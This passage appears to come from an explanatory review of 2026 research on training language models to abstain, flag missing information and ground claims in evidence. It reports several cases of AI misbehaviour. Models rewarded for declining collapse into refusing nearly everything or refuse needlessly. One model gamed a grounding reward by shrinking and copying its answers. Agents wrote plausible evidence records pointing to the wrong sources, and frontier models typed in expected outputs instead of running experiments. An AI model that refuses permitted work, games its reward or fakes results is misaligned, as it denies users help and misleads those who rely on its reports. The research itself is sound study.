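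Before training, Qwen2.5 1.5B detected 4.6% of the gaps in one test. A prompt warning that information might be missing raised this to 45.7%, and the training raised it to 90.8%. For the 3B version, the prompt alone reached 81.5% and the training 88.0%. Training therefore added more where the prompt alone worked less well, and it may add less for large models. Every test problem was missing one number needed to solve it, and a missing number is easier to detect than missing support for a causal claim.

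If a model is rewarded too much for declining, it may decline everything. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for declining that starts from 1 − p, where p is the model's estimated chance of answering that question correctly. An attempt receives an average reward of p, so on that basis answering is better when p is above 50%. A further penalty is meant to prevent the model from collapsing into refusal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse mathematically. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question. If the model declines every time, all its answers receive the same reward, so it can't learn from the comparison.

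The mix of training examples also affects how often a model answers or declines. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, asked 39 open-weight models the same questions with and without the necessary evidence. Most answered too often. Gemma 4 31B, for example, answered 23% of questions when the evidence was missing and declined 7% when it was present. In training experiments, more examples of declining reduced unsupported answers but increased needless refusals. When the examples of answering and declining came from different datasets, models could learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking the evidence.

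Rewarding a model for supported sentences can also make its answers less useful. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5 9B to maximise the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported. The share rose from 87% to 99%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14 and contained fewer of the expected facts, and the proportion of copied text rose from 39% to 73%. When the researchers penalised copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

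They then rewarded only sentences that were in the model's own words, added information beyond the question, and were supported by the passages. Across their tests, this typically cut the error rate of such sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones. For someone who needs exact figures, copying is a smaller problem than short answers, because a copied sentence usually keeps a number together with its conditions.

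Some training rewards traceability. *TRACER* (2026) rewards agents when the evidence records they write match what their tools returned. Without that reward, an agent could still write records that looked plausible but pointed to the wrong evidence. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) made scientific integrity one of five criteria in the reward for Faraday, an agent that reproduces figures from published papers. They report that Faraday ran the underlying experiment, whereas frontier models sometimes typed in the expected outputs. The study didn't test the integrity criterion separately, so the other four may explain the difference.

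### What these methods cost

Evidence rules can remove supported claims along with invented ones. In the Paper Pilot test, they reduced supported numbers from 261 to 173 in gpt-4o-mini's drafts and from 338 to 203 in GPT-5.2's, though some of the lost numbers may have been repeats. In Mohammadi's test, the added instruction led Llama to withhold 7% of the answers that the material contained, while Haiku withheld none. A reader who sees a placeholder should check the files before concluding that the evidence doesn't exist.

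Placeholders also leave someone else to find the evidence or drop the claim. Paper Pilot requires a person's approval at eight points and specifies a record with 13 fields for each claim, so a paper with 100 claims would need up to 1,300 entries. Jha and colleagues did not measure this workload. For an ordinary report, it makes sense to keep full records only for the claims a decision depends on.

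Tags can be wrong, and a wrong "finding" tag may be worse than none if the reader skips a check because of it. Jha and colleagues did not measure how accurately models tag claims. In Mohammadi's final check, the author and the better of the two judges disagreed on 8 of 30 verdicts, mostly about whether an answer went slightly beyond its source. The person who relies on a claim should therefore open the evidence cited in its tag.
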